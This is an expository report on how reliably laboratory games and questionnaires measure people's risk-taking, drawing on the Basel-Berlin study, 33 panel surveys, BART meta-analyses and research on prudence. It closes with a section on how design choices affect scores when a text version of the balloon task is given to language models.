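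R at least reflects a lasting tendency. When 109 of the Berlin participants repeated the battery six months later, their first and second R scores correlated at 0.85. The average correlation was 0.68 for self-reports, 0.65 for frequency measures and 0.46 for tasks. Because the sample was small, the plausible range for the tasks was 0.29 to 0.63. For studies that can't spend a day on testing, Frey and colleagues suggest a single health-risk scale, which correlated 0.79 with R, or one general question about taking risks, which correlated 0.57. Both figures are slightly too high, since the scale and the question were themselves used to calculate R.

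### Evidence from 33 panels

One sample of young adults in two cities could be unusual. Bagaïni and colleagues pooled 33 longitudinal panels, studies that question the same people repeatedly, with 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. Because the panels had waited anything from months to 20 years between tests, they fitted a curve for how the retest correlation falls with time:

r(t) = rel × [1 − c × (1 − sᵗ)]

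Here rel is the reliability, c is the share of the reliable differences between people that can change, and s is the stability of that changeable part from one year to the next. For example, with rel = 0.6, c = 0.5 and s = 0.9, the retest correlation would be 0.6 for an immediate retest and 0.48 after five years. The curve separates noise, which lowers the correlation from the start, from real change in people, which lowers it gradually.

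Average reliability was 0.61 for self-reports, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. The tasks were less reliable even than questionnaires about mood and emotion. They were also less reliable than in Berlin, where the six-month gap before the retest should, if anything, have lowered reliability. Large surveys can rarely use the long versions of tasks found in laboratories, which may account for some of the difference.

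Reliability also depended on the area of life. Frequency measures ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks, self-reports from 0.66 for recreation to 0.52 for work, and tasks from 0.33 for investment to 0.21 for insurance. High reliability doesn't necessarily mean that a measure captures how much people like risk. Smokers, for example, tend to keep smoking whether or not they like risk, because nicotine is addictive.

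Measures of the same type again agreed only modestly, with average correlations of 0.41 among self-reports, 0.21 among frequency measures and 0.20 among tasks. Measures of different types agreed less, with averages of 0.15 between tasks and self-reports, 0.06 between self-reports and frequency measures, and 0.02 between tasks and frequency measures. Unlike in the Basel-Berlin study, self-reports agreed better with tasks than with frequency measures.

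The choice of domains could easily produce such a reversal. Bagaïni and colleagues tried to predict the size of each correlation from features of the measures, the respondents and the panel, and explained 27.6 per cent of the variation. Of that, 11.2 percentage points came from whether the two measures covered the same domain, and 7.5 from whether they were of the same type. Average correlations for particular combinations of type and domain ran from about −0.2 to 0.8. For a study of risky driving, choosing a measure that deals with driving therefore matters more than choosing between a game and a questionnaire.

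### The limit that noise sets

Low reliability could by itself produce low correlations. To see how much it can explain, suppose that the scores X and Y on two measures each consist of a true value and a random error:

X = T + E

Y = U + D

If the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other, they widen the spread of the scores but add nothing to their covariance, the average product of the two scores' distances from their means. The covariance of X and Y is then the same as that of T and U. The reliability of X is the share of its variance that comes from true values, r₁ = var(T)/var(X), and the reliability of Y is r₂ = var(U)/var(Y). Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of X and Y gives

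observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

The observed correlation between two measures with reliabilities r₁ and r₂ can be at most √(r₁ × r₂), because their true correlation cannot exceed 1. A retest correlation estimates reliability because, if the person hasn't changed, the two scores share only the true value.

In the Basel-Berlin study, the average reliability was 0.46 for tasks and 0.68 for self-report measures. With those reliabilities, the highest correlation we could expect to observe between a task and a self-report measure is √(0.46 × 0.68) = 0.56. The observed average was far lower, at 0.06. Dividing 0.06 by 0.56 gives 0.11 as an estimate of the correlation without noise. The table applies this correction to the average correlations from Frey and colleagues and from Bagaïni and colleagues.

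| Pair of measures | Basel-Berlin, observed | Basel-Berlin, corrected | Panels, observed | Panels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and task | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Self-report and self-report | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Frequency and frequency | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Task and self-report | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Task and frequency | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Self-report and frequency | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

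Noise explains little of the disagreement between tasks in the Basel-Berlin data. The corrected correlation of 0.17 is probably too high, because the correction used retests six months apart and so treated real changes in participants as noise, whereas participants did the different tasks within hours of each other. When Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately, the correlations rose substantially, but the gap between the tasks and the other measures remained.

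Noise is a more plausible explanation in the panel data. Taken at face value, a corrected correlation of 0.80 means that the tasks measured nearly the same thing, but with a lot of noise. This could be true, since the tasks all concerned money or work and many may have been similar lotteries. But the correction is unstable when reliability is so low. The tasks' reliability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.34. A reliability of 0.34 gives a corrected correlation of 0.59, while 0.17 gives 1.18, which is impossible. Frey and colleagues cite advice to correct only when both reliabilities are at least 0.7, and the typical task's reliability is below that.

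The correlation between tasks and reported activities is much less ambiguous, at about 0.05 after correction in both sets of data. If these averages are roughly right, even a noiseless version of the typical task would predict almost nothing about how much a person smokes, drinks or gambles.

Bagaïni and colleagues also tested whether noise explains the disagreement by checking whether pairs of more reliable measures correlated more strongly. Reliability accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in correlations, and they see little support for noise as the main reason. The test has a weakness, because reliability doesn't affect the correlation between two measures that truly have nothing in common. For such pairs, though, noise doesn't explain the lack of correlation.

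### Why a dependable effect can rank people badly

Many laboratory tasks come from experiments that compare conditions, and such experiments work best when everyone reacts in the same way. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that this same feature makes a task bad at telling people apart. They measure reliability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

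If people hardly differ, the numerator is small and even modest noise swamps it.

Suppose a researcher triples the size of the loss in the CCT, and 50 people turn about five fewer cards on average. The true drop varies between people with a standard deviation of half a card, and the measurement error in each person's drop has a standard deviation of one card. The average drop is then about 32 times its standard error, so the experiment will practically always replicate, but the reliability of each person's drop is only 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. If the true drops varied with a standard deviation of two cards instead, the experimental result would be weaker, with an average about 16 times its standard error, but reliability would be 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and the drops would rank people far better.

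Hedge and colleagues found this pattern when they gave students seven well-known tests of attention, self-control and perception twice, three weeks apart. In one test, people look at a large letter made up of small letters and respond faster to the large one. This difference in speed was robust and similar in size in both sessions, yet its estimated reliability was zero. In another test, people react more slowly to an arrow when its neighbours point the other way. In the first sample, the reliability of this slowing was 0.40, although the reaction times used to calculate it had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.66. Subtracting one reaction time from another removes general quickness, which accounts for much of the difference between people, and leaves the noise from both. An impulsivity questionnaire completed by the same students had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.91.

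The paradox probably explains only part of the trouble with risk-taking tasks. The usual BART and CCT scores are simple averages, so they don't lose reliability through subtraction. People in the Basel-Berlin study also varied about as much on the tasks as on the self-reports, with a standard deviation that was typically 30 per cent of the mean for a task score and 32 per cent for a self-report. But the differences between people were less stable over time on the tasks than on the self-reports.

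*Clarifying the reliability paradox* emphasises that poor reliability affects group comparisons as well as correlations, contrary to a common belief. If smokers and non-smokers truly differ by half a standard deviation, a task with a reliability of 0.46 will show a gap of only 0.34 standard deviations (0.5 × √0.46). Detecting that gap would take roughly twice as many participants as with a perfectly reliable task.

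### Different games, different ingredients

Perhaps the tasks disagree because each measures a different component of risk-taking. In BART, for instance, people have to learn the odds, whereas in the CCT and price lists they are told them. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, looked more closely at six of the tasks from the Basel-Berlin study. They classed people as risk-seeking if they took more risk than a risk-neutral player would. Nobody was risk-seeking on BART, but 79 per cent were on the CCT. Only 13 per cent of participants were classed the same way in all six tasks, compared with the 9 per cent expected if each task's results were shuffled among participants.

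The BART result reflects the benchmark more than the players, since few people pump more than 64 times. Comparing ranks avoids this problem, but the correlations were still only between 0.06 and 0.34. The highest was between two price lists, and the lowest was between Holt and Laury's list and the CCT. This is roughly what one would expect if scores correlate only because of features the tasks' designs have in common, although 0.34 is low for two versions of the same method.

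Pedroni and colleagues then tested whether the preferences underlying people's choices were consistent across tasks. They used cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people may distort probabilities and give losses more weight than equal gains. The median weight on losses, relative to equal gains, was 1.36 and 1.64 on two lottery tasks but 0.43 on the CCT, where a loss counted for less than half as much as an equal gain. People with a high weight on one task did not reliably have a high weight on another, with rank correlations between 0.01 and 0.12. Allowing for numeracy, measurement error and learning in BART made little difference.

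Pedroni and colleagues suspect that people construct a risk preference in response to each task rather than bringing a fixed one to the laboratory. If risk preference instead has separate components, each task could still be a good measure of one of them. But if BART and the CCT measure different components, researchers have to validate each task separately, because evidence that one is valid doesn't show that the other is. The components would also have to be stable, and a retest correlation of 0.46 is weak support for that.

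### More trials and better models

The easiest way to reduce noise is to test for longer. If a test has reliability r and someone makes it k times as long with equivalent items, its reliability becomes

k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Quadrupling the length of a task with a reliability of 0.46 should therefore raise its reliability to 0.77. In practice, players may get bored or change their strategy, and extra trials on the same day don't reduce differences between days. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* uses data from more than 250 people who completed a battery of tasks over several days. It shows that reliability rises with the number of trials, but that some tasks may need more than one session before scores are as stable as a trait.

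Redesigning a test can also make it more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports reliable differences between people in fewer than 100 trials, after changes that made participants attend to the conflicting information. Those were tests of mental control, and similar changes may not work for a balloon game. Even perfect reliability would leave risk-taking tasks only weakly correlated with each other. On the Basel-Berlin figures, removing all noise from two typical tasks would raise their correlation from 0.08 to about 0.17.

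Combining tasks in a joint model has had mixed results. R was more stable than nearly all of the measures that went into it, because those measures had something lasting in common, but the factor for lottery choices was not much more stable than the individual lottery tasks. In *Can We Infer Inter-Individual Differences in Risk-Taking From Behavioral Tasks?*, Palminteri and Chevallier (2018) suggest that the model used, cumulative prospect theory, may be partly responsible. It doesn't account for what a player has just won or lost, and different combinations of its parameters can produce the same choices. Palminteri and Chevallier recommend models that include learning and are fitted to everyone jointly, so that the group's data make each person's estimates more stable. This seems worth trying, but a better model cannot recover a stable preference if the choices don't reflect one.

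Palminteri and Chevallier also suggest that the tasks may measure attitudes to risk accurately, but that those attitudes change. They treat a person's attitude to risk at any moment as the sum of a lasting trait, slow changes with age, current mood, time of day and chance. A task captures the attitude at that moment, while people answering a questionnaire have to average over years of memories. Repeated testing, which smartphones have made easier, could separate these influences. This account would explain why scores differ between January and June. It is a weaker explanation for the low agreement between tasks that people completed on the same day, most of them in a single morning, unless attitudes to risk change by the hour.

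### Do self-reports agree for the wrong reason?

Self-reports do better than the tasks on nearly every check, but some of their agreement with other measures may arise because those measures are also questionnaires. Palminteri and Chevallier note that this was true of the frequency measures in the Basel-Berlin study, whose content also overlapped with the self-report scales. People who have just described themselves as adventurous may exaggerate how often they take risks so that their answers seem consistent.

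Frey and colleagues have some answers to this. Participants filled in the questionnaires one after another, which could have inflated the correlations, but they also did the tasks one after another, and the task scores did not agree with each other. Frey and colleagues also point to the high retest correlations, but this is weaker evidence, since a person's flattering picture of themselves can last six months. Their best evidence is a meta-analysis they cite on impulsivity, a related trait. Self-reports correlated about 0.5 with descriptions by people who knew the respondent, while behavioural tasks correlated about 0.1 with those descriptions. Friends may believe some of what a person says about themselves, but they also see what the person does, so a habitual way of answering questionnaires is unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.5 by itself.

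Measures that share a method don't always agree. In the panels, self-reports and frequency measures correlated at only 0.06, although people supplied both by answering questions about themselves. So bias probably doesn't explain all of the agreement among self-reports, but we can't tell from these data how much it explains. Palminteri and Chevallier propose comparing both questionnaires and tasks with evidence that doesn't depend on what respondents say, such as breath tests for smoking and medical records. Without such evidence, we can't rule out that some of the 0.13 correlation between self-reports and risky activities in the Basel-Berlin study comes from people giving consistent answers about themselves.

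## Testing scores against real-life risk-taking in people

A task whose scores correlate weakly with scores on other tasks may still predict real-life risk-taking. For example, the number of pumps on BART could be unrelated to buying volatile shares and still help identify teenagers who will drink heavily. Researchers can only find out by measuring both the score and the outcome in the same people.

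### How a criterion study works

In the simplest design, a researcher gives a few hundred people the balloon task, asks them how much they smoke, drink and gamble, and correlates their answers with how many times they pumped the balloon. Most of the studies below use this design because it's cheap, but the correlation can mislead in several ways.

If researchers measure drinking on the same day as the risk-taking test, years of drinking may already have affected how the person plays. If they measure it two years later, that later drinking can't have affected the score. But most people who drink a lot at the time of the test still drink a lot two years later, so a good study also compares people who drank equally at the start.

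People may also report their behaviour inaccurately. If they forget or hide some of their drinking, and this is unrelated to how they perform on the test, the correlation comes out too low. Court records, insurance claims and blood tests avoid this problem, but they miss whatever nobody recorded. When the test is itself a questionnaire, people who exaggerate both on the test and when reporting their behaviour can make the correlation too high.

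Many researchers compare patients with healthy controls, which tends to exaggerate how well a score separates ordinary people. Dekkers and colleagues, for instance, compared 81 boys with ADHD to 99 without it, and excluded boys with borderline symptoms from the control group. That is sensible for studying ADHD, but it leaves out many of the boys who would be hardest to classify from a test score. If the correlation between pumps and a symptom scale is 0.1 in the whole population, a researcher who compares only the top and bottom tenths of the scale would find a gap of about 0.35 standard deviations in pumps, equivalent to a correlation of 0.17.

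Finally, age, sex and ability can affect both the score and the outcome. The correlation between score x and outcome y after controlling for a third variable z is

r(xy·z) = [r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)] / √[(1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²)]

If pumping and drinking correlate at 0.15, and being male correlates at 0.3 with each, the correlation after controlling for sex is (0.15 − 0.09)/0.91, or about 0.07. More than half of the original correlation would come from men doing more of both. Controlling for a skill can also reveal a link between smoking and a taste for risk. People who are good at working out when to stop may pump more but smoke less, which would hide the link if the analysis didn't control for that skill.

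Researchers can control for too much. If men drink more because they like risk more, controlling for sex removes part of what the researcher wanted to measure. This matters little to someone who only wants to predict drinking, because they already know each person's age and sex and need to know what the task adds.

### Early results for BART

By these standards, the first results for BART were good but not conclusive. In the original study, *Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking*, pumping correlated with questionnaires on sensation seeking and impulsivity, and with reported addictive, unhealthy and unsafe behaviour. It also explained some of the differences in behaviour that demographics and the questionnaires did not. Few tests of this kind have such evidence of incremental validity. Dekkers and colleagues cite correlations of 0.28 to 0.44, found by Lejuez's group, between BART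 scores and young adults' reports of behaviours such as smoking, drinking, drug use and gambling.

Lejuez, Aklin and colleagues then tested 26 high-school students in *Evaluation of the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART) as a predictor*, and again found that those who pumped more reported more risky behaviour. Despite the word "predictor" in the title, the students were reporting what they already did. In a study by MacPherson and colleagues, also cited by Dekkers and colleagues, adolescents' BART performance did predict their alcohol use two years later.

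With only 26 students, chance can strongly affect the correlation. If the correlation in such a sample were 0.4, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.68. A correlation would have to exceed 0.39 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so if the true correlation were 0.1, any significant positive result would overstate it roughly fourfold or more. If journals mostly publish significant results, published small studies will report large correlations even if the true correlations are small.

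### Larger samples and weaker relations

The correlations shrank as the evidence grew. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing 20 Years of Evidence on the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)* combines 1,665 effect sizes from 237 studies with 51,932 participants. It finds "no to low" external validity, meaning that BART scores were at best weakly related to behaviour outside the task. It finds the same for convergent validity and for known-groups validity, which is whether groups expected to differ in risk-taking, such as drug users and non-users, get different scores.

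The BART's test–retest reliability, by contrast, was satisfactory, so noise is unlikely to explain its weak relations with behaviour. People seem to play the game fairly consistently, but how they play is only weakly related to how much they drink or gamble.

Publication bias is a natural explanation for the decline, but later researchers may also have tested different people or used shorter versions of the task. The meta-analysis documents a related problem called measurement flexibility. Researchers administered and scored BART in many different ways, and some of these differences affected the results. When a task can reasonably be scored in several ways, even an honest researcher can end up reporting the score that correlates best with drinking.

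A more vivid game might predict real-life risk-taking better. In *Relationship between virtual reality balloon analogue risk task and risky decision-making*, Ju and Wallraven (2023) had 170 young Korean adults inflate a balloon that swelled towards their faces in a virtual reality headset. Two or three days later, they drove a simulated car along a cliff. At the last fork, trees or pedestrians suddenly blocked the safe road, and the driver had to choose between that road and the one leading to the cliff's edge.

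This study's strengths are that the researchers observed the outcome instead of asking about it, and did so on a later day. BART scores correlated at 0.15 with both choosing the cliff road and driving speed in the emergency. Forty of the 84 people with high scores chose the cliff road, compared with 26 of the 86 with low scores.

Both correlations only just reached significance, and when Ju and Wallraven entered all the measures in one regression, neither driving measure was significantly related to the BART score. Splitting people into high and low scorers gave a more favourable result. The bigger problem is that the driving measures may not be good measures of risk-taking. Ju and Wallraven counted the cliff road as the risky choice, but a driver who takes it to avoid hitting pedestrians may be considerate rather than reckless. The cliff choice and driving speed were also almost unrelated,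 with a correlation of 0.06, so they are unlikely to both be good measures of risky driving.

Studies that give people both games and questionnaires are more informative, because they test both methods against the same criterion. The supplement to *How people know their risk preference* (Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues, 2020) lists nine studies, most of which make this comparison. In one, Szrek and colleagues (2012) gave 351 people the DOSPERT questionnaire and a single question about their general willingness to take risks. Both predicted smoking, problem drinking, not wearing a seat belt and risky sex better than BART or Holt and Laury's price list did. In another, Tynan (2018) found that DOSPERT predicted 383 people's reports of risky behaviour, but BART, the Iowa Gambling Task and a version of the Columbia card game did not. This agrees with the average correlation of 0.03 between tasks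 and frequency measures in the Basel-Berlin study. Arslan and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, so their list may omit studies in which the games did well, but it would take many such studies to outweigh the meta-analysis.

### Lotteries, shares and insurance

Lottery tasks should predict financial risk-taking better than other kinds, since buying shares or insurance resembles choosing between gambles. Dohmen and colleagues (2011) tested this with a large German household survey. Respondents rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and some also answered a question about a hypothetical lottery. In Arslan and colleagues' summary of the results, the rating predicted self-employment, smoking, owning shares and playing sport, with between 7,345 and 13,571 people in each analysis. Answers to the lottery question predicted only share ownership.

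This result is weaker evidence against the lottery question than it seems, because fewer people answered that question, which made small relations harder to detect, and no money depended on the answer. The rating's four significant results are also less impressive than they appear, because with 7,345 people even a correlation of 0.03 is significant at about the 1 per cent level.

In *Do Measures of Risk Attitude in the Laboratory Predict Behavior under Risk*, Charness, Garcia and colleagues (2019) addressed the second of these problems by offering real money. They recruited 1,122 people from a representative Dutch panel and tested each person with one of five methods. One was the same kind of self-rating, with an extra question about financial risks. The other four were an investment game, a choice among six lotteries, Holt and Laury's list, and a complicated pair of lists based on prospect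 theory.

All participants also made three decisions in the experiment that were framed as financial choices. They divided €100 among three projects, insured an endowment of €10 against loss, and picked a fixed or variable mortgage. Most of the risk measures predicted the choice of projects and mortgage, but only Holt and Laury's list predicted the insurance decision. The simpler methods generally did better than the complicated lists.

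Charness and colleagues also had survey data on six real decisions:

- how much people had saved
- what share of their money was in risky investments
- whether they owned investment property
- whether they had financial insurance
- whether they had chosen a higher deductible on their health insurance
- whether they were self-employed

The 36 regressions covered two self-ratings and four incentivised measures, and controlled for age, sex and income. No relation was significant, even at the 10 per cent level.

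The samples were small, between 86 and 234 people according to Arslan and colleagues, so any one of these regressions could easily have missed a correlation of 0.1. But if all 36 correlations had been 0.1, at least eight should on average have been significant at the 10 per cent level. None were, so it is unlikely that all the measures had even this modest predictive power.

Charness and colleagues also combined the four incentivised measures into one estimate of risk preference. A one standard deviation increase in willingness to take risks was associated with 0.04 standard deviations less in savings and 0.03 less in risky investments, the latter being the opposite of the expected direction. Based on the reported p-values, the plausible range is about −0.13 to 0.05 for savings and −0.13 to 0.07 for risky investments. These ranges are consistent with small relations, but not with anything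 close to the 0.28 to 0.44 found in the early BART studies.

A measure can predict the choice of a mortgage in an experiment but not the purchase of insurance in life. Charness and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people in an experiment see the probabilities, whereas investors have to guess them, and two equally cautious people may guess very differently. Couples also make financial decisions together, and many households take professional advice, so even an accurate measure of one person's attitude to risk would predict the household's investments badly.

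Lotteries did better in other studies. Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) surveyed 11,418 people and found that, among the men, hypothetical gambles explained more of the variation in investment decisions than the general rating did. But only the rating was also significantly related to self-employment, drinking and smoking. Galizzi and colleagues (2016) found that lotteries predicted body mass index and how much fruit and vegetables people ate better than ratings did, though few of their measures predicted much.

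Pooling data from decades of experiments may eventually show how typical these results are. Crosetto (2022), who is doing this, says the map of correlations between tasks and behaviour "is far from being complete". In a presentation of the project, which by then had data on 17,321 people, Crosetto used "predictive validity" for correlations between tasks and questionnaires. In this report, these count as convergent validity unless the questionnaire asks about actual behaviour.

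### Prudence and temperance

Schneider and Sutter (2026) argue in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* that the lotteries may be measuring the wrong aspect of risk. Most lottery tasks measure risk aversion, the dislike of variance. Schneider and Sutter also measured two "higher-order" risk preferences, which concern how a risk is distributed or combined with other risks.

One of their tasks shows the difference. Each option has four equally likely payoffs, in an experimental currency called taler:

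- Option A: 30, 70, 100 or 100
- Option B: 50, 50, 80 or 120

Both options have an average of 75 taler and a standard deviation of 28.7, so a person who cares only about average and variance is indifferent between them. Each gives an even chance of 50 or 100 taler, with an extra gamble of plus or minus 20 added to one of those outcomes. Option A adds the gamble to the 50, and Option B adds it to the 100. People who choose B are *prudent*, which means they prefer to face a risk when they are better off. Choosing B also avoids the worst outcome, 30 taler.

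*Temperance* is a preference for keeping risks apart. A temperate person who must accept two independent gambles would take one in the good situation and one in the bad, rather than both in the same situation.

Economists define all three preferences by the shape of the utility function u, which gives the value a person places on an amount of money:

- risk aversion = −u″/u′
- prudence = u‴/u′
- temperance = −u⁗/u′

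The number of dashes shows how many times u has been differentiated. u′ is the value of a little extra money, and u″ is how that value changes as the person gets richer. u″ is negative for a risk-averse person, who values an extra taler less when they already have many. u‴ is how u″ changes as the person gets richer. If someone demands a smaller premium for the same gamble as they get richer, u‴ is positive and they are prudent.

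Schneider and Sutter tested 658 pupils at four German schools, nearly all aged 10 to 18. Each pupil made 18 choices between a sure payment and a gamble with an even chance of paying either of two amounts. The computer adjusted the sure payment until it had roughly found the amount the pupil considered equal to the gamble. Schneider and Sutter used six such amounts to draw an approximate utility curve and calculate the three preferences, and used three of the six to calculate simpler versions of risk aversion and prudence directly. The pupils could win real money, and afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about their behaviour.

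The table gives the change in each behaviour, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure. Each figure comes from a separate regression that controls for age, sex, cognitive ability, impatience and family background. The first two columns use the simple versions, and the last uses the general self-rating.

| Behaviour | Risk aversion | Prudence | Self-rated willingness to take risks |
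|---|---|---|---|
| Unhealthy behaviour | −0.03 | −0.11 | 0.08 |
| Addictive behaviour | −0.04 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Smartphone addiction | −0.04 | −0.13 | 0.08 |
| Saving | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| Risky investment | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Cautious planning | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Long-term prevention | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Eco-friendly behaviour | 0.09 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

Prudence predicts the health behaviours better than risk aversion does, while risk aversion better predicts long-term prevention (such as working for good grades to keep one's options open) and eco-friendly behaviour. With the full utility curves, prudence had coefficients between −0.14 and −0.16 for the three health outcomes. Temperance was related to cautious planning (0.17) and slightly to risky investment (−0.03).

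This evidence suggests that attitudes to risk are relevant to these pupils' health habits, which an economist who measured only risk aversion would have missed. The result doesn't depend entirely on fitting curves. Counting how often pupils chose the prudent option in three tasks like the one above gave coefficients of −0.07 to −0.09 for the health behaviours.

However, the contrast between prudence and risk aversion is less sharp than Schneider and Sutter suggest. In the simple version, the 95 per cent intervals for addictive behaviour overlap, at about −0.18 to −0.06 for prudence and −0.11 to 0.03 for risk aversion. In the version based on utility curves, the standard error for risk aversion is more than three times as large as the one for prudence, so a sizeable effect of risk aversion remains possible. The two measures also correlate at 0.56, because they come from the same choices. For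 most outcomes, Schneider and Sutter removed what the two had in common from risk aversion but not from prudence, so any effect of the shared part is attributed to prudence. They report very similar results without this step, which makes it less of a concern.

The measure of real-life behaviour has the weaknesses of the simplest design, since pupils reported their own behaviour on the same day as the test. The effects are also small, with a coefficient of −0.15 corresponding to roughly 2 per cent of the differences in unhealthy behaviour. Prudence may help explain why plain risk aversion fails to predict real-life risk-taking, but it doesn't predict it as strongly as BART scores did in the early studies.

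### What people remember when they rate themselves

The self-rating is a single question that takes seconds to answer, with no money at stake, but it often predicts real-life risk-taking as well as the games do, or better. This is partly because the rating is more reliable. If a task and a rating both had a true correlation of 0.3 with smoking, the average reliabilities that Bagaïni and colleagues found would reduce the observed correlation to 0.15 for the task and 0.23 for the rating.

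Schneider and Sutter offer a second explanation, that the rating reflects prudence and temperance as well as risk aversion. In their data, the rating was related to all three, and it no longer significantly predicted unhealthy behaviour after they controlled for prudence and temperance. But its relation to unhealthy behaviour was barely significant before they added these controls (0.08, with a standard error of 0.05), so a small change would have been enough to make it non-significant.

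In two German surveys, Arslan and colleagues asked 3,493 people to rate their willingness to take risks, explain what they had been thinking of as they did so, and list the biggest risks they had taken in the past year. About 2,500 gave answers detailed enough to classify.

Across both questions, respondents most often mentioned investments (771 times), relationships (760), traffic (645) and careers (612). They wrote about buying a house, moving, separating from a partner or founding a company. More than half clearly described risks they had taken, while only 2 per cent described risks they had avoided. In the survey that asked whether the past year's risks had been worthwhile, 68 per cent of those who had listed a risk said yes.

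People made these large decisions voluntarily and often lived with the consequences for years. A balloon game samples 20 minutes of behaviour for small stakes, whereas a person answering the question can draw on a lifetime of choices. They also know things that an observer would miss, such as whether they had the training to ride a motorcycle fast, or whether they quit a job as a bold move or a last resort.

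To check whether the memories contained real information, Arslan and colleagues had three coders read each person's text and guess how that person had rated their own risk-taking. The average guess had a modest correlation of 0.27 with the actual rating, so other people can partly see why someone calls themselves a risk-taker. However, the explanations are not fully independent of the ratings, because respondents wrote them after choosing a number and may have picked memories to fit it.

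### When both answers come from the same person

Nearly all the criteria in these studies are self-reports, which gives questionnaires an unfair advantage over games, possibly because their content overlaps with the criteria. Investments were the most common topic in people's explanations, so a correlation between the rating and owning shares may partly reflect people remembering that they own shares. The correlation can still be useful for prediction, since past behaviour is often a good guide to future behaviour. But it would be wrong to say that an underlying taste for risk explains why people own shares.

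Smoking and drinking are a better test, because hardly anyone had them in mind. Respondents mentioned smoking only seven times and drinking 15 times. Arslan and colleagues point out in their supplement that the rating still predicted smoking, drinking and gambling in the Basel-Berlin study, so people were evidently not just reporting the same habit twice.

Participants may have exaggerated both on the questionnaires and when reporting their drinking. This can explain why those two measures correlate, but not why the number of pumps in the balloon game doesn't correlate with reported drinking. The reports would have to be very inaccurate to hide a real correlation with pumps, and reports that inaccurate would be unlikely to have produced the early correlations of up to 0.44.

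The rating is probably a somewhat better predictor than the usual games, but nobody can say with confidence how much better until more studies use records. In Charness and colleagues' sample, the rating predicted none of the six real decisions either.

### Picking out the riskiest fifth

Suppose a youth service works with 1,000 teenagers and can offer a prevention course to 200. It wants to reach the 200 who will take the most risks over the next year, so it invites the 200 with the highest scores. The table assumes that scores and risk-taking both follow bell curves. The correlation of 0.03 corresponds to the average for tasks in the Basel-Berlin study, and 0.4 corresponds to the upper end of the early BART results.

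| Correlation | Riskiest 200 who get a place | Places that go to others | Gain over drawing lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 160 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 42 | 158 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 48 | 152 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 76 | 124 | 36 |

With a correlation of 0.03, testing 1,000 teenagers would identify two more of the intended group than choosing at random. With a correlation of 0.1, it would identify eight more than choosing at random, which might be worthwhile if the test were free and the course harmless. With a correlation of 0.15, about the size of the effects of prudence on health behaviour, it would identify 52 of the intended group in total.

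Even with a correlation of 0.4, the service would miss 124 of the 200 riskiest teenagers. If it invited the 500 highest scorers instead, it would reach 145 of the riskiest, along with 355 others. That may be fine for a course on safe driving, but it would be hard to defend if a high score meant losing a driving licence.

The service should also compare the test with the information it already has. If it can already identify 70 of the 200 riskiest teenagers from age, sex and last year's drinking, a balloon task with a correlation of 0.1 could not replace that information. Adding the task could identify at most a few more, and even fewer if the teenagers who pump a lot are mostly those the service had already identified from last year's drinking.

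## Giving the tasks to a language model

To give the balloon task to a language model, an evaluator has to rebuild the game in text. This requires several design decisions that a psychologist testing a volunteer on a screen never faces, and each can change the score. Changing one software setting could raise the same model's score from 20 pumps to 40, which is the entire difference between the models in the evaluator's example.

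### Turning pumps into words

In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave text versions of seven psychology experiments, including BART, to 35 models. For BART, they told the models that each successful pump was worth a point and the goal was to maximise the final score. They used 30 balloons of three kinds, labelled with letters instead of colours. For each pump, the model answered with a single character, 0 to inflate or 1 to stop.

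Coda-Forno and colleagues also had to change the score because some models inflated every balloon until it burst, which left no unburst balloons to average. They used the average number of attempts to inflate, including those on burst balloons.

If a model answers in sentences, the evaluator needs a rule for turning them into choices, and a bad rule can greatly distort the result. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) describes an investment game in which many replies from two GPT models hit a length limit before stating a decision, so the software recorded the last option mentioned. Under this rule, and without a prompt to set a goal, the two models were recorded as choosing the riskiest gamble in 45 and 36 per cent of decisions. Among replies that stated a final decision, the figure was about 5 per cent. The cut-off replies may have differed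 in other ways, but the higher figures are not a sound measure of appetite for risk.

The evaluator can ask the model about each pump separately or ask once how many pumps it wants. Asking about each pump preserves the repeated temptation of the original game, but it turns small differences in the tendency to pump into large differences in score. Suppose a model pumps with probability p each time, however large the balloon is. If balloons never burst, it will make p/(1 − p) pumps on average before stopping. That is 19 pumps for p = 0.95 and 39 for p = 0.975, so a difference of 2.5 percentage points roughly doubles the score. Asking once for a number avoids this, and it shows how far the model meant to go even if the balloon bursts. But it also lets the model calculate or remember the best number more easily.

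### What the model knows about the balloon

When the odds are hidden, as in CogBench, the first few pumps depend on the model's guess about how soon balloons burst. If the evaluator states the odds, a model that has to maximise its average score should work out the best number of pumps, 64, whatever its attitude to risk.

The evaluator must also decide whether the model sees the results of earlier balloons, which it usually can't remember unless they are in the prompt. If the evaluator clears the history, every balloon is the model's first, which gives many separate measurements of its initial guess but no chance to learn. If the evaluator keeps the history, the model can learn, but it can also get stuck repeating itself, and a lucky or unlucky start affects all its later choices. The results of thirty balloons in one game are therefore not independent.

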